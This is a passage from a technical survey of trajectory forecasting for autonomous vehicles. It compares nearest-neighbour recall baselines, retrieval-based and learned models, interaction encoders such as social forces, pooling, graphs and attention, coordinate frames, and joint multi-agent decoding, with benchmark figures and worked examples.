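With one guess, the baseline copies B and forecasts that the car will be at (108, 73) on the map. With two, it adds A's stop at (100, 76). If the car stops at (100, 77), the error is 8.9 metres with one guess and 1 metre with two. The constant-velocity model would put the car at (100, 82), which is 5 metres off. If the car's earliest position had been just 30 centimetres further south, A would have been the nearest case instead of B.

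The baseline yields several futures because the data contain drivers with similar histories who went on to do different things. Every candidate is a path that somebody drove. Averaging the neighbours would lose this advantage, since the average of A and B ends at (10.5, −4), halfway between a stop and a turn.

The nearest-neighbour baseline stores training cases instead of network parameters, so its memory use and search time both grow in proportion to the data. Argoverse 1 has 205,942 training cases of 50 positions each, which fill about 82 megabytes at four bytes per number. A plain search compares the 40 numbers in an agent's history with the same numbers in every stored case, which takes about 8 million comparisons. With 50 agents in the scene and ten updates a second, that becomes about 4 billion comparisons a second, which a graphics processor can handle. For larger datasets, an index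 can reduce the work by skipping most of the stored cases, but it sometimes misses the true nearest one.

### Adding a map

Chang and colleagues tried two ways of adding map information to the baseline. The simpler one, pruning, drops candidate paths according to how often they leave the drivable area, so a slightly less similar candidate can replace one that passes through a building.

The nearest-neighbour baseline can also search in coordinates based on lanes. A program finds up to ten lane centrelines that the car might follow. For each, it records how far the car has travelled along the centreline and how far it is to the side at each time step. The baseline searches for similar histories in these coordinates and bends the copied continuation to follow the lane. A car following a curve then has similar coordinates to one on a straight road, so any stored case of a driver keeping to a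 lane can help predict its path.

### Results on the two Argoverse datasets

This table combines minFDE figures from Chang and colleagues with those from Wilson and colleagues, who tested the same baselines on cars, buses and motorcyclists in an early release of Argoverse 2. WIMP is the attention-based network from the cross-dataset tests.

| Method | Argoverse 1 (3 s), one guess | Argoverse 1, six guesses | Argoverse 2 (6 s), one guess | Argoverse 2, six guesses |
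|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 7.89 m | – | 17.44 m | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 7.88 m | 3.29 m | 11.71 m | 4.94 m |
| Nearest neighbour, pruned | 7.62 m | 3.19 m | – | – |
| Nearest neighbour, lane coordinates | 8.12 m | 4.02 m | 15.51 m | 10.08 m |
| WIMP | – | 1.14 m | 7.71 m | 2.90 m |

There is no good evidence on Argoverse 1 or Argoverse 2 that copying a single nearest neighbour beats a well-implemented constant-velocity baseline, which predicts a straight line. On Argoverse 1, the neighbour is no better. On Argoverse 2 it seems much better, but probably only because the constant-velocity baseline used there was weak. Gadzhiev and Morochko's stronger version had a final error of 11.62 metres on a similar test, almost the same as the single neighbour's 11.71.

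On both datasets, the baseline's error is 58% lower with six guesses than with one, entirely because of best-of-$K$ scoring. WIMP's error on Argoverse 2 falls by a similar 62%. Comparing the two methods at equal $K$ is more informative. The nearest-neighbour error is 52% higher than WIMP's with one guess and 70% higher with six.

Chang and colleagues write that lane coordinates help the baseline as the number of guesses, $K$, grows, but in their results the version without them has lower error at one, three and six guesses. The lane version does stay on the road more often. With six guesses, 4% of its candidates leave the drivable area, compared with 13% for the plain version. One likely cause of its higher error is that a forecast tied to the wrong lane stays wrong even if it predicts the car's speed well.

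With six guesses on Argoverse 1, the lane version's minFDE was 5.32 metres when it made one forecast along each of several centrelines and 4.02 metres when it made several forecasts along fewer centrelines. Varying the speed along a lane covered the real outcomes better than varying the lane, which fits the earlier finding that errors for cars come largely from changes of speed.

Wilson and colleagues were surprised that lane coordinates failed on Argoverse 2. The failure is not specific to the lookup, because lane coordinates also raised the single-guess error of their recurrent network from 8.28 to 12.71 metres. WIMP also takes the map as an input and had the lowest error with six guesses, so the problem is probably how the lookup and the recurrent network use the map.

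Wilson and colleagues also broke the plain baseline's errors down by type of road user. With six guesses, minFDE was 5.87 metres for cars, 2.80 for cyclists and 1.31 for pedestrians. The car figure is higher than the 4.94 metres in the table, so the two runs must have differed. They warn against treating pedestrian forecasting as solved, since a small error about a person can matter more than a large one about a car.

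### How much recall can solve

In *Action Sequence Predictions of Vehicles in Urban Environments* (2020), Zaech, Dai and colleagues tested what a forecast misses when it relies on similar stored cases. They used Argoverse 1's maps to label each driver's manoeuvres over the next three seconds. Their nearest-neighbour baseline averages the labels of the closest stored cases and did best with 100 of them. They compared it with a network that receives the car's motion, the lane centrelines and the other vehicles. They scored both by average precision, for which random guessing gives a score equal to the manoeuvre's share of the labels.

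| Manoeuvre | Share of labels | 100 nearest neighbours | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising in lane | 87.5% | 95.3% | 97.8% |
| Left turn | 4.0% | 39.7% | 67.9% |
| Right turn | 3.2% | 35.4% | 68.4% |
| Left lane change | 2.9% | 8.6% | 33.5% |
| Right lane change | 2.4% | 8.0% | 39.4% |

Zaech and colleagues suggest that turns are easier to recall than lane changes because their paths have a more distinct shape. Before a lane change, a car's history looks much like that of any car staying in its lane, and most of its 100 nearest neighbours stayed in their lanes.

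The baseline can score almost as well as the network overall and still miss nearly all cases of a particular manoeuvre. On 2,245 hand-labelled cases, the baseline's first choice was right 81.2% of the time and the network's 82.5%. The baseline recognised 99.6% of the pure cruising cases but only 1.4% of those in which a driver changed to the left lane and then cruised. The network recognised 65.7% of these lane-change cases.

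In the same experiments, a network that received only the car's own motion had a mean score of 37.5% over the five manoeuvres, almost the same as the baseline's 37.4%. For this task, looking up similar histories seems to extract about as much from a car's own motion as a trained network does. Adding the lane centrelines raised the network's score to 60.2%, and adding the other vehicles as well raised it to 61.4%, which suggests that the baseline mainly lacks information about the lanes.

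Current models are far more accurate than simple recall on Argoverse 2. DeMo's minFDE with six guesses is 1.17 metres, about a fifth of the baseline's 5.52 metres over all types of road user, although the baseline's figure comes from the early release. However, the baseline is only a lower limit on what recall can achieve. It weights all past positions equally, although the latest ones usually matter most, and a better measure of similarity might find more useful cases in the same data.

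How a benchmark divides its data also affects how much a method can gain from recalling training cases. Chang and colleagues set aside separate parts of each city for validation and testing, so a test case never comes from a street in the training data. Wilson and colleagues split Argoverse 2 at random, so the same junction can appear in both training and test cases. The plain baseline gains little from this because normalisation removes the location, but a network that receives the map could identify the junction and use what drivers did there in the training data.

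### From stored paths to learned models

Several kinds of learned model still reuse recorded paths but replace the crude search. *CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) stores only the future paths and treats forecasting as a choice from a fixed *trajectory set*. To build the set, Phan-Minh and colleagues sampled 20,000 recorded paths and repeatedly picked the one that covered the most paths not yet covered. One path covers another if they are never more than a fixed distance apart. Fewer than 2,000 paths were enough to bring every six-second path in the sample within 2 metres of a member of the set. A network then assigns a probability to each member. In training, the right answer is the member closest to the path the driver took.

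The network's input can include the map and other agents, so the choice of path no longer depends on matching histories. On nuScenes, one of CoverNet's five most likely paths stayed within 2 metres of the true path throughout in 33% of cases, compared with 13% for the best competing model and 9% for constant velocity. That version of CoverNet chose from a mix of recorded paths and paths computed from the car's current speed. With a set of 2,206 recorded paths alone, the figure was 24%. The single most likely path from that set ended 11.36 metres from the true endpoint on average, slightly worse than the constant-velocity model's 11.21. A larger set covers the possible futures in finer detail, but a network needs more data to learn which path to choose.

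The competing model was a version of MultiPath, which uses *anchors*. An anchor is a typical path that the network selects and then corrects. The corrections allow a small set of anchors to produce precise forecasts. Some later models learn their anchors in training, as abstract vectors that don't correspond to any recorded path. *EgoCogNav* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes such vectors as a form of memory held in the network's parameters.

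*MANTRA* stays closer to the original lookup. Marchetti and colleagues store pairs of past and future paths in a memory, but encode the pasts with one network and the futures with another. The model retrieves the pairs whose encoded pasts are most similar to the new car's, and a third network combines each retrieved future with the new car's past to produce a new path. A small controller adds a training case to the memory only if the model would otherwise have forecast it badly.

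They compared this with a plain nearest-neighbour search on KITTI, an older driving dataset, with five guesses and a four-second horizon:

| Version | Cases in memory | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain nearest neighbour | 8,613 | 4.68 m |
| *MANTRA*, storing every training case | 8,613 | 3.64 m |
| *MANTRA*, without normalised rotation | 2,170 | 3.58 m |
| *MANTRA*, copying the stored future | 190 | 3.12 m |
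| Full *MANTRA* | 190 | 2.48 m |

The full model has about half the error of the plain search while storing only 2% of the cases. Storing every case increases its error, probably because the five closest cases are then near-copies of one another, which makes most of the guesses redundant. Normalising the rotation shrinks the memory because the model no longer needs to store the same turn in every compass direction. The plain search does badly on this small dataset, where its error with five guesses is about the same as that of a linear regression with one, at 4.73 metres.

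*SMEMO* (2022) points out that *MANTRA* uses no social information. *MANTRA*'s retrieval of past and future pairs is still in use, for example in *AIS-Based Vessel Trajectory Prediction Using Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2026), which applies it to ships.

Other recent systems retrieve whole scenes. In *RealDrive* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025), a planner for the ego vehicle looks up similar traffic scenes in its training data and gradually adapts the expert driver's actions to the present scene. The system measures similarity with a network trained for planning, and excludes clips from the same recording because they would reveal the answer. On Waymo's data, the planner's collision rate was 40% lower than that of the same kind of planner without retrieval. This test used recorded traffic, which cannot react to the planner's choices.

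*Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) returns to a bank of individual paths. The model picks six of 4,096 recorded futures, and a second network adjusts them to fit the scene. Choosing the bank's contents by clustering worked far better than choosing them at random. On Argoverse 2, the model's minFDE is 1.33 metres with six guesses and 4.37 with one, compared with DeMo's 1.17 and 3.74. The model's main advantage is that an engineer can see which recorded paths it started from. The bank consists mostly of vehicle paths, and Vivekanandan and colleagues acknowledge that it represents pedestrians and cyclists only coarsely.

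The search in *Recall to Predict* also differs from the original baseline by using more than the agent's own history. Vivekanandan and colleagues inspected the weights that decide which information shapes the search. About 42% of the weight went to neighbouring agents and less than 8% to the agent's own past, almost all of it to the last four time steps. About half went to a placeholder that lets the model ignore its inputs. These weights don't measure how much worse the forecasts would be without the neighbours.

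## How models take neighbouring agents into account

After summarising an agent's own motion, a model still needs a way to use the motion of the agents around it. Copying the most similar stored case does not provide one, because scenes differ in the number and positions of road users. Most learned models use a separate component for this, the *interaction encoder*.

### The common structure

Makansi and colleagues describe a framework that fits most published forecasters. A *history encoder* $\psi$ turns each agent's past into a vector $z_i$, a list of numbers that summarises its motion. The interaction encoder $\xi$ computes another vector $e_{ij}$ for each pair of agents and combines these into a single vector $\bar e_i$. A *decoder* $\vartheta$ turns $z_i$ and $\bar e_i$ into a forecast:

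$$z_i = \psi(H_i), \qquad e_{ij} = \xi(H_i, H_j), \qquad \bar e_i = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, e_{ij}, \qquad \hat T_i = \vartheta(z_i, \bar e_i)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the model counts another agent $j$ as a neighbour of agent $i$, for example because the two are close, and 0 otherwise. Agent $i$ has $n_i$ neighbours.

The average in the third formula works for any number of neighbours in any order, but it dilutes the ones that matter. If a car has nine parked cars around it and one that is about to cut in, the one cutting in contributes only a tenth of $\bar e_i$. Much of the later work on interaction encoders has sought better ways to combine the neighbours.

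### Social forces

The oldest encoder still in use has no learned parts. *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995) represents a walker's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn as a force acting on them. *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* points out that, unlike physical forces, social forces need not be equal and opposite, so one person can step aside for another who walks straight on.

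With $\dot p_i$ for the walker's velocity and $\ddot p_i$ for the acceleration, the model is

$$\ddot p_i = \frac{s_i u_i - \dot p_i}{\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} f_{ij} + \cdots$$

The first term pulls the walker back towards a desired speed $s_i$ in a desired direction $u_i$, with $\tau$ = 0.5 seconds. The second adds up the repulsion from every other person. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 for people inside the walker's 200-degree field of view and 0.5 for people outside it. The dots stand for repulsion from walls, attraction to friends or shop windows, and random fluctuations.

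The repulsion depends on how close the walker is to the ground that the other person is about to cover:

$$f_{ij} = -\nabla V(b_{ij}), \qquad V(b) = V_0\, e^{-b/\sigma}, \qquad b_{ij} = \tfrac12 \sqrt{\big(\lVert r_{ij}\rVert + \lVert r_{ij} - \dot p_j \Delta t\rVert\big)^2 - \lVert \dot p_j \Delta t\rVert^2}$$

where $r_{ij} = p_i - p_j$ and $\Delta t$ is 2 seconds. The two distances in the bracket run from the walker to the other person's present position and to the position that person will reach in two seconds. Points with the same $b_{ij}$ form an ellipse around that stretch of ground. Helbing and Molnár set $V_0$ to 2.1 m²/s² and $\sigma$ to 0.3 metres.

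Suppose a man is walking east and a woman 2 metres ahead of him and half a metre to his left is walking west at 1.3 metres per second. In two seconds she will cover 2.6 metres. He is 2.06 metres from where she is now and 0.78 metres from where she will be then, so $b$ is 0.57 metres. The factor $(V_0/\sigma)\,e^{-b/\sigma}$ is $7 \times 0.147$, or 1.03. Multiplying it by the slope of $b$ gives a repulsion of 1.16 m/s². This mostly pushes him to the right, away from her path (1.13 m/s²), and slows him down only slightly (0.26 m/s²). If she were standing still in the same place, the repulsion would be less than 0.01 m/s².

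In simulations, this rule reproduced some behaviour of real crowds. On a walkway 10 metres wide, people heading in opposite directions sorted themselves into about four lanes, although the model has no term for lanes. At a narrow door, the flow alternated between two opposing groups.

The size of the repulsion in the model depends on where the other person is going but not on where the walker is going. If a man walks straight at someone standing still, the repulsion is only 0.25 m/s² at a distance of 1 metre. It points directly backwards, so it does not turn him aside. With these parameters, it balances his urge to walk at 1.3 m/s when he is 30 centimetres from the other person, and he stays there until a random fluctuation moves him sideways. The model also requires his destination as an input, which a forecaster does not know. Helbing and Molnár say it describes nearly automatic reactions,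 so it does not represent the negotiation that settles which of two merging drivers goes first.

### Pooling

Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Social LSTM*, replaced the hand-written force with a learned one. Each person has a copy of the same LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. To connect the copies, the model lays a grid on the ground around person $i$ and adds up the neighbours' summaries in each cell $(m, n)$:

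$$G_i^t(m,n) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}_{mn}\big[p_j^t - p_i^t\big]\; z_j^{t-1}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{mn}$ is 1 if neighbour $j$ is in cell $(m, n)$ and 0 otherwise. Alahi and colleagues used a grid of 32 by 32 cells and summed the cells in blocks of 8 by 8, which leaves 16 blocks of 128 numbers each. The network compresses these numbers and feeds them into the next step of the LSTM along with the person's own position.

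A neighbour outside the grid has no effect, and neighbours in the same block merge into one sum. The layer that compresses the grid also has separate weights for each block. *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2018) points out that training on a neighbour in one cell therefore teaches the network nothing about a neighbour in the next cell. To fix this, the paper uses a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights everywhere on the grid. It also aligns the grid with the lanes of the road.

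Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Social GAN*, dropped the grid. For each other person in the scene, however far away, a small feed-forward network (MLP) takes the relative position and the motion summary and produces a vector. The model then keeps the largest value in each place of the vector:

$$\bar e_i = \max_{j}\; \mathrm{MLP}\big(p_j - p_i,\; z_j\big)$$

Social GAN's pooling is much faster than Social LSTM's grid. On the same graphics processor, a twelve-step forecast took 0.15 seconds with Social GAN's pooling, 2.61 seconds with Social LSTM's and 0.03 seconds with a plain LSTM. But Social GAN's pooling keeps only the maximum of each value across neighbours, so a tight group whose members produce similar vectors gives a result much like that for one person. The result also does not show which neighbour supplied which value.

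Pooling has continued in simpler forms. *SocialCircle* (Wong, Xia and You, 2023) divides the space around a person into angular sectors and averages three quantities over the people in each sector: how far they moved during the observed period, their distance and their direction. These averages are easy to interpret, but they may not match any actual person. If one person is 1 metre away and another in the same sector is 9 metres away, the average distance is 5 metres.

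### What the designers' ablations found

*Social LSTM* and *Social GAN* both report ablations of their own interaction encoders on ETH/UCY. *Social GAN* also includes a reimplementation of Social LSTM. The table gives the average and final displacement errors across the five scenes for 4.8-second forecasts.

| Model and who ran the test | No neighbours | Neighbours' positions only | Full encoder |
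|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM, Alahi and colleagues | 0.44 / 0.98 | 0.28 / 0.64 | 0.27 / 0.61 |
| Social LSTM, rebuilt by Gupta and colleagues | 0.70 / 1.52 | – | 0.72 / 1.54 |
| Social GAN (best of 20), Gupta and colleagues | 0.58 / 1.18 | – | 0.61 / 1.21 |

In the original test, pooling cut the average error by more than a third. A simplified version, whose grid records only which cells are occupied, achieved nearly all of that gain. Adding the neighbours' motion summaries lowered the average error by a further 0.01. The summaries helped most in the crowded Univ scene, where they cut the error from 0.35 to 0.27, but they slightly raised the error in the ETH and Hotel scenes.

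The rebuilt version showed no gain. Gupta and colleagues write that Alahi and colleagues, unlike them, first trained their network on synthetic data. Alahi and colleagues generated this data by simulating crowds with the social force model. If that training explains the difference, part of Social LSTM's ability to avoid people came from Helbing and Molnár's formula. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain LSTM's errors also differ greatly between the two papers. Alahi and colleagues define their average error as a mean of squared distances, but that doesn't explain the gap either, since the final errors differ just as much and are plain distances in both papers.

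*Social GAN*'s own pooling made the forecasts slightly worse. Average error rose most in Univ, the most crowded scene, from 0.60 to 0.76 metres. Gupta and colleagues defend the pooling with a different test, in which they sampled 300 forecasts for each of four artificial encounters, such as two people meeting head-on or one person meeting a group. The model predicted collisions without pooling, but with it people stepped aside or slowed down. Errors scored separately for each person can miss this kind of improvement, as the comparison of marginal and joint scores showed. Still, four invented scenes are weak evidence, and the gain does not always carry over to real crowds. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes that Social LSTM's forecasts still sometimes collide.

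### Graphs with directed edges

A grid treats every neighbour alike, whether it is a pedestrian or a bus. Graph models instead draw a link, or *edge*, between agents that may affect each other, and they can treat each kind of edge differently. *Trajectron++* (2020) uses directed edges, so one agent can influence another without the reverse being true. Each type of agent has a perception range $R$, and agent $j$ counts as a neighbour of agent $i$ if it lies within the range for $i$'s type:

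$$a_{ij} = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert \le R_{\mathrm{type}(i)}, \qquad \bar e_i^{\,c} = \mathrm{Enc}_{\mathrm{type}(i),\,c}\Big(\sum_{j \text{ of type } c} a_{ij}\, x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the neighbour's state, such as its position and velocity, and each pair of agent types has its own encoder. If the range is 30 metres for cars and 10 metres for pedestrians, a car and a pedestrian 20 metres apart have one edge between them, and only the car's forecast takes the other agent into account.

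The model adds up all neighbours of one type before it encodes them, and uses attention, explained below, only to weigh the types against each other. The sum can hide where neighbours are. For example, if the states contain relative positions, a cyclist 5 metres to the left and another 5 metres to the right add up to a position of zero. Makansi and colleagues built a variant with a separate edge for each neighbour, because two pedestrians can affect the same agent in different ways. The ablation in *Trajectron++* varies the vehicle dynamics, the map and the ego vehicle's plan but not the edges, so it does not measure what the graph contributes. When Makansi and colleagues tested the model independently, its forecasts on the standard benchmarks did not depend on neighbours.

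Recent graph models give each edge its own weight. *MAVEN-T* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a weight based on distance, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is 10 metres, so a vehicle 30 metres away keeps about 1% of the full weight. It drops vehicles more than 50 metres away. A car travelling at 120 km/h would reach a stationary queue 60 metres ahead in under two seconds, but the graph would have no edge between them.

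Learned weights then adjust the graph. In the first graph attention networks, the score that agent $i$ gives to neighbour $j$ was

$$\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W z_i \oplus W z_j]\big)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end, $a$ and $W$ are learned, and LeakyReLU is a function that shrinks negative numbers. The expression inside the function splits into a part that depends only on $i$ and a part that depends only on $j$. Every agent therefore ranks its neighbours in the same order, and a merging car and a pedestrian on the kerb would both put the same vehicle first. A newer version, GATv2, removes the problem by applying $a$ after the function instead of before it. Duan and colleagues say that they use GATv2 for this reason, although the formula in their paper is the older one.

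Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, rebuild the graph of vehicles at every time step. Each directed edge carries the spatial relation and relative motion of two vehicles. Their model first estimates whether each vehicle will change lanes, then uses that estimate to guide the prediction of its path. They report that their ablations support each component. They trained and tested the model on recordings of multi-lane highways, which have no crossings or pedestrians.

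### Attention

Attention lets the current situation determine how much each neighbour counts. The model multiplies each agent's summary by three learned matrices to produce a *query* $q$, a *key* $k$ and a *value* $v$. It compares the query of the agent it is forecasting with the key of every neighbour. The better the match, the larger the share of that neighbour's value in the result:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{l} \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad \bar e_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

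where $d$ is the length of the query. *VisionTrap* (2024) combines agents in this way, with the agent's own summary as the query and its neighbours as keys and values.

For example, a car on a ramp might have the query (1, 1) and three neighbours. Each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

| Neighbour | Key | Match $q \cdot k$ | Divided by $\sqrt 2$, then exponential | Weight | Value |
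|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the main road | (2, 1) | 3 | 8.34 | 0.73 | 4 |
| Parked van | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.03 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Pedestrian on a bridge | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −2 |

The result is $0.73 \times 4 + 0.18 \times 0 + 0.09 \times (-2)$, or about 2.7. A plain average would give 0.7. Each agent has its own query, so the pedestrian's forecast can weight the same neighbours differently.

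The weights always add up to one, even if no neighbour matters, so a model needs some way to discard the result, such as a placeholder that can absorb the weight. A single layer also compares agents only two at a time. Comparing the ramp car with the main-road car does not directly show that the main-road car is about to brake for the vehicle in front of it. Designers therefore stack several layers, so that the main-road car's summary already reflects the vehicle ahead when the ramp car attends to the main-road car. A network made of such layers is a *transformer*.

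Attention takes much more computation in busy scenes because the model scores every pair of agents. With 50 agents there are 2,500 scores per layer, and with 100 there are 10,000. MAVEN-T's large model computes attention inside windows of 4 by 4, which takes 16 scores per agent however many agents there are. The next layer shifts the windows by half their width so that information can cross their borders. Duan and colleagues still do not intend this model to run in a vehicle, so they train a small recurrent network to imitate its features, attention weights and forecasts. The small network has about a sixth of the parameters and runs in 14.6 milliseconds on a computer built for vehicles and robots.

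In *Trajectory Mamba*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) replace much of the attention with a *state-space model*, which reads a sequence once and updates a running state at each step, so computation grows in proportion to the sequence's length. They report a fourfold cut in computation and more than 40% fewer parameters than existing methods on the two Argoverse datasets. The method suits time steps because they have a natural order. Agents have no such order, so a state-space model that read them as a list could give a different forecast if the list were reordered.

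### Coordinate frames

A model needs agents' positions as coordinates before it can compare them, and those coordinates depend on where the origin is and which way the axes point. This dependence led the networks to make poor predictions on the Hotel scene in ETH/UCY.

Using one coordinate frame for the whole scene, usually centred on the ego vehicle, takes the least computation. *VisionTrap* does this to avoid recalculating the relations between agents for each agent. However, the same left turn then has different coordinates in each part of the scene, and the network must learn all of these versions.

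An *agent-centric* model moves the origin to the agent it is forecasting and rotates the axes to match that agent's heading, much as the nearest-neighbour baseline does. Every forecast then starts from the same position, which makes learning easier. But the model must convert and encode the whole scene again for each agent it forecasts. In *Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticise this repetition as inefficient and an obstacle to studying relations among agents, though their own model, RealMotion, also centres the scene on the agent of interest.

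A *query-centric* model encodes each agent and each piece of the map in its own frame and describes the relation between two elements separately. *QCNeXt* (2023), which uses the same encoder as QCNet, attaches the relative position to the neighbour's key and value before computing attention. The description $r_{ij}$ typically contains the distance, the direction, the difference in heading and the gap in time. Suppose a car at (100, 50) is heading north and a cyclist at (94, 58) is heading east. Seen from the car, the cyclist is 10 metres away, 37 degrees to the left, and on a heading 90 degrees clockwise from the car's. Rotating the map or moving its origin changes the coordinates but not these numbers.

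The next table shows how many pairs of elements one attention layer must score to forecast every agent in a scene with 150 map elements, if every element attends to every other.

| Frame | 50 agents | 100 agents | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the scene | 40,000 | 62,500 | none |
| One per agent | 2,000,000 | 6,250,000 | encode the scene again for each agent |
| Relative positions between pairs | 40,000 | 62,500 | compute and store a description of each pair |

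With one frame per agent, doubling the number of agents triples the computation. In practice, models reduce all of these figures by leaving out distant elements. Song and colleagues, for example, keep only what lies within 150 metres of the main agent. The problem also doesn't show up in single-agent benchmarks, since a model that forecasts one agent per scene encodes the scene only once. An ego vehicle in city traffic may have to forecast the paths of dozens of agents.

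Query-centric encoding also saves computation over time. A summary of where a car was two seconds ago, expressed in that car's own frame at that moment, remains valid later, so the vehicle making the forecasts could reuse it instead of recomputing it at every update.

### Maps and agents in one transformer

Current models represent both agents and map elements as *tokens*, vectors that each stand for one element of the scene. They cut lanes and crossings into short lines, and a small network turns each line into a token. Attention can then work on any mixture of agent and map tokens. Designs differ mainly in whether all tokens attend to each other at once.

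*Foresight in Motion* (2025) uses a small convolutional network to reduce each agent's history to one token, and another network to do the same for each map element. A self-attention layer, in which every token attends to all the tokens, then combines their information. With 50 agents and 150 map elements, this takes 40,000 attention scores. The model then lays a grid of learned queries over the scene as seen from above, and each cell gathers information from the tokens by attention. *Social LSTM* also used a grid, but here learned weights determine how much each token contributes to a cell.

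Using one token per agent keeps computation low, but attention can then select only whole agents, not particular moments in their past. If a car braked briefly two seconds ago, the model can use that to predict another agent's path only if the car's token encodes it.

QCNet keeps a token for every agent at every past time step. *Mode-as-Sequence* sets out how the encoder combines them:

1. Map elements attend to one another.
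2. Each agent attends to its own past.
3. Each agent attends to the map.
4. Agents attend to one another.

The model runs the last three steps twice. Splitting attention into these steps saves a great deal of computation. With 50 agents, 50 past time steps (five seconds on Argoverse 2) and 150 map elements, attention among all tokens at once would need about 7 million scores per layer. One round of steps 2 to 4 needs 625,000 (125,000 for time, 375,000 for the map and 125,000 for the agents). However, an agent cannot attend directly to what a neighbour did at an earlier moment. That information must first pass through the neighbour's later tokens.

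Trajectory Mamba instead groups the elements by their effect on traffic. Huang and colleagues encode pedestrians together with traffic lights because both can make a car wait. This is reasonable for pedestrian crossings. They tested the model on Argoverse 1 and 2, but the map attributes of Argoverse 2 do not include signals, so the results on that dataset may provide little evidence about encoding traffic lights this way.

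*DONUT*, also from 2025, uses a single network to process past paths and predict future ones. At each stage, an agent's token attends to that agent's earlier tokens, the map, and the latest token of every other agent. After proposing a stretch of path, the model moves the reference point to the end of that stretch, so that relative positions are measured from where the agent is likely to be.

The last step of a forecast matters for interaction. A car on a ramp may be 100 metres from the merge point, and the vehicles approaching that point will affect it, rather than those beside it now. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) therefore uses extra coordinate frames. The model runs continuously, so it already has $K$ forecasts for each agent from the previous update. It places a frame at the end of each one and encodes the surroundings there, using far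 fewer elements than in the main encoding around the agent. *SHARP*, another streaming model from 2026, adds similar information about the areas around the endpoints. Its attention mask also links each agent's new token with the same agent's earlier ones, whereas other streaming models match them by position alone.

Carrying information forward in this way can keep a neighbour in the forecast after it disappears from view. Song and colleagues give the example of a car about to give way to a pedestrian whom the sensors can no longer see. In their comparison on Argoverse 2, RealMotion had a minFDE of 1.24 metres with six guesses and 3.93 metres with one, compared with 1.38 and 4.42 metres for a version without the memory. This comparison does not isolate the value of remembering neighbours, because they also changed how they cut up the training data, and the memory includes the agent's own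 earlier forecasts.

Many recent gains have come from other parts of the model. *Mode-as-Sequence*, for example, mainly takes over QCNet's encoder and concentrates on the decoder.

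## How models forecast several agents together

An interaction encoder gives a model information about each agent's neighbours, but the model can still predict each agent's future separately. Luo and colleagues observe that research on interaction has concentrated on the encoder, while the final paths often come from a small network that treats agents one at a time. A joint decoder has to show which of the agents' futures would occur together.

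### Why multiplying marginal forecasts fails

In the evenly matched merge of cars A and B, multiplying the two marginal forecasts gives a crash and a standoff a 25% chance each. The result can be worse when one car has an advantage. Suppose A goes first in 60% of such merges:

| Outcome | True probability | Product of the marginal forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Both first (crash) | 0 | 0.24 |
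| Both second (standoff) | 0 | 0.24 |
| B first, A second | 0.40 | 0.16 |

B goes first in 40% of cases, but multiplying the agents' separate probabilities makes that outcome less likely than either a crash or a standoff. A model limited to three joint candidates would therefore drop the only real alternative to its first choice.

Deleting the pairs of paths that collide removes the crash, but the standoff still ranks above "B first". Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *M2I* (2022) that two paths can be unrealistic even if they don't collide, because a driver who turns near another car would slow down to keep a safe distance.

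Scoring every combination of the agents' candidate paths takes too much computation in a busy scene, since eight agents with six paths each have $6^8$ = 1,679,616 combinations. Most road users do not affect most others, so a decoder can reduce this computation by linking only the agents likely to meet. It can also produce a few complete scenes directly.

### Re-scoring pairs of marginal forecasts

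Luo and colleagues keep the marginal forecasts and correct the way they combine. Their model, JFP, works in four steps:

1. A marginal forecaster called MultiPath++ gives each agent six paths, with a probability $c_i^k$ for each.
2. The model links two agents if their most likely paths come close together.
3. For each linked pair, a small network compares every path of one agent with every path of the other and gives each of the 36 pairings a penalty $E_{ij}$. Pairings that cannot both happen should get a large penalty.
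4. The model combines the probabilities and penalties into a joint probability for each choice of paths $k_1, \dots, k_n$:

$$P(k_1, \dots, k_n) \;\propto\; \prod_i c_i^{k_i} \prod_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} e^{-E_{ij}(k_i,\,k_j)}$$

In the evenly matched merge, suppose the penalty is 5 for the crash and the standoff and 0 for the other two outcomes. The weight of each impossible outcome falls from 0.25 to $0.25 \times e^{-5}$, or 0.0017. After rescaling, each impossible outcome has a probability of 0.3%, and each of the other two has 49.7%.

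For larger groups, JFP uses *message passing* to avoid listing every combination of paths. For each path of B, the algorithm adds up how well A's paths fit with it, adjusts that path's probability, and passes the result along B's other links. Luo and colleagues saw little benefit beyond three rounds of message passing. If seven agents are each linked to the ego vehicle but not to one another, the network scores 7 × 36 = 252 pairs of paths instead of 1.7 million combinations.

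On Waymo's interactive validation scenes, the two forecast agents overlapped in 3.0% of cases with JFP and 6.4% with MultiPath++ alone. JFP also reduced the joint minFDE from 2.33 to 1.96 metres. In a second test that covered every agent in the standard scenes, the single-agent error was 0.74 metres for both MultiPath++ and the JFP version that links agents only to the ego vehicle. JFP's gain therefore came from combining much the same paths better.

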